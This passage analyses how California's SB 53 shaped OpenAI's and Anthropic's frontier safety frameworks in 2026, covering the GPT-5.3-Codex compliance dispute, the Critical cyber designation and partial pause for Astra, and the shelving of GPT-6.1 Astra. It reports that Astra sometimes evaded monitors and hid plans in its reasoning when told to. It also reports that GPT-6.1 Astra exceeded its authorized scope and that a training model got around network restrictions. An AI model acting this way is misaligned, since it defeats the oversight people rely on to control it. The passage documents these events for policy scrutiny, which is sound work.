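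In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". When Anthropic abandoned the pledge, it did so openly, but SB 53 probably had nothing to do with that, because the pledge was in the voluntary document.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken its framework came in February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards were meant to stop a model from going rogue, for example by deceiving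 its developers or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It argued that a model needs these extra safeguards only if it combines High cyber ability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for autonomy, only proxy measures. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

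The dispute is over how to read two tables in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The first lists the safeguards required at each level. Its entry for High cyber ability includes safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, and does not mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with", on which OpenAI relied, appears in the neighboring column, which describes the possible harm. The second table, under the heading of long-range autonomy, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model reaches High in any category. That could mean any High model, or only a High model that also has long-range autonomy.

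OpenAI therefore had a point about the second table, but the first one supports the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had worked on SB 1047 for one of its sponsors, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. However, reports of the dispute tended to miss that the first table requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment", while its rule for external release concerns misuse by customers. If OpenAI broke the misalignment requirement, it did so mainly through its own staff's use of the model rather than the public launch.

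A court would also have had to decide which document was binding in February, more than three months before OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI's reply, as Nolan reports it, disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant but not whether the law applied to it. A judge who found the wording ambiguous might have held that against OpenAI, as courts often do with the party that drafted a contract. But courts hesitate to impose penalties under unclear rules, and if anyone had accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its compliance, it could have invoked the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

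OpenAI could easily have avoided the problem by adding the autonomy condition to its framework before the launch. It would then have had 30 days to publish the change and a reason for it. Instead, it explained its reading of the framework in the safety report released with the model. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

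The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time, and its November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws. Other states have also turned to general law. In August, a group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and faulted the company for not confirming that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition believed OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Consumer protection law generally forbids deceptive claims, so a company that misrepresents its safeguards could face a case even in states with no frontier AI law.

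### What OpenAI put in its binding document

The Frontier Governance Framework contains neither of the disputed tables. It defines three tiers of model ability for cyberattacks, for weapons of mass destruction and for loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation, and it does not tie particular safeguards to any tier. There is no public evidence that the complaint led OpenAI to leave the tables out, and European rules also shaped the document. Still, nobody could bring the same complaint under the new text.

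| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Role, according to OpenAI | Its own approach, which may go beyond the law | Its framework under SB 53 |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Highest cyber level | "Critical" | "Tier 3", in almost the same words |
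| Rule for development at that level | Halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards | None specific to the tier |
| Rule for deployment | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Remaining risk must be within "acceptable" levels |
| Weaker safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model without them | Possible on three conditions | No such provision |

The binding document covers smaller disasters, as SB 53 requires, but it is less specific about what happens after a bad test result. It still says that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce that risk to an acceptable level. This resembles SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk, except that OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

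### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach that level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the underlying computer.

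At the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contained no such standard, and OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company did not mention a new version in its statements at the designation and the release.

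OpenAI paused only part of its work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and a longer hold on the company's largest planned training run. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met stricter security rules, while workloads that already met the rules continued. The large run restarted on 28 August.

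Whether this satisfied the halt rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied on 7 August, OpenAI arguably should have stopped all work on Astra until it had settled on a full set of safeguards. If it applied only once the company was sure, the new safeguards were already in place. OpenAI could also argue that it had specified adequate controls for each workload before letting it continue. Outsiders cannot check that argument against the framework, which has no Critical standard to compare the controls with.

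OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, just under four weeks after the first warning. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to people doing defensive work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

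OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient under its Preparedness Framework. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitors backed up the model's own refusals. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but it did not give one in its 1 September statement, so readers could not tell whether Astra had passed comfortably or narrowly.

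OpenAI's release statement, *Safety overview* (2026), also reported that when testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes get past the company's monitors and was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. Monitoring was one of the safeguards the release depended on. OpenAI judged that Astra's better behavior in other tests outweighed these results. Under its framework, the company's leaders make that judgment and may accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

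The threshold affected Astra's release. OpenAI delayed parts of the work, restricted access and ran monitoring that used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI cited the threshold and the Hugging Face attack together as the reasons for the slowdown, so it is impossible to tell how long the threshold alone would have delayed Astra.

SB 53 had little to do with that delay. The halt rule was in the voluntary document. The Frontier Governance Framework mainly covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, and it covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

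### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model that a developer finished testing but did not release as planned. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests and that OpenAI had dropped plans for an October release. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company holds back models like this one when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

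OpenAI did not mention SB 53 in that explanation, and it did not attribute the decision to a particular threshold. The explanation does fit OpenAI's reasoning for the first Astra. The company had argued that criminals might misuse a model with Critical cyber ability, and that such a model might attack something on its own. It addressed the second danger partly by pointing out that Astra respected the limits on its tasks. If Astra's successor had comparable cyber ability and did not respect those limits, OpenAI could not have made the same argument for releasing it.

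The framework therefore probably influenced the decision, but OpenAI's leaders had other reasons for caution. On 20 September, a model in training got around the company's network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. California's attorney general was also investigating the company. A release that went wrong that autumn would have been very damaging whatever the framework required.

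The law may have made the decision harder to reverse. Once OpenAI had concluded that the remaining risk was unacceptable, releasing GPT-6.1 Astra without further safeguards would have violated its binding framework and therefore SB 53. But that duty would have depended entirely on the company's own conclusion. If its leaders had judged the risk acceptable, the attorney general would have had no number to cite against them.

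OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also prepares *safety cases*, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. The requirements come closer to a release gate than anything in either state's law, but OpenAI would be legally required to follow them only if it wrote them into its binding framework.

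### How much legal weight do the promises carry?

SB 53 has given published commitments some legal weight. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked mainly embarrassment. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI, the company had to argue that it was complying with a statute. Separate compliance documents are further evidence, since a company that thought the duty meaningless would have had less reason to keep its voluntary promises out of them. OpenAI put its legal department in charge of updating its compliance document.

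But a company can lawfully lower its standard in several ways. It can revise the binding framework and explain why within 30 days. It can keep the stricter promise in a voluntary policy, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Or it can write an exception into the framework in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allows it to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that OpenAI admits the reduction, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. If the binding framework contained a clause like that, OpenAI could use it without revising the framework.

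Vague standards have much the same effect. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk would be enough at any level of danger, so the phrase does not distinguish one level from another. The phrase "acceptable levels" in the binding framework has the same weakness.

The events of 2026 fit the second reading better. The strictest rules either company published, Anthropic's pledge to pause and OpenAI's order to halt development, were both in voluntary documents. Anthropic deleted its rule, and OpenAI applied its own in a way that outsiders could not check. The binding documents could still matter if a company skips a step it plainly promised. OpenAI has promised to document why it considers each deployed model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification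 would fail. An attorney general who asked for the document on Astra could establish whether it existed without proving that the model was dangerous.
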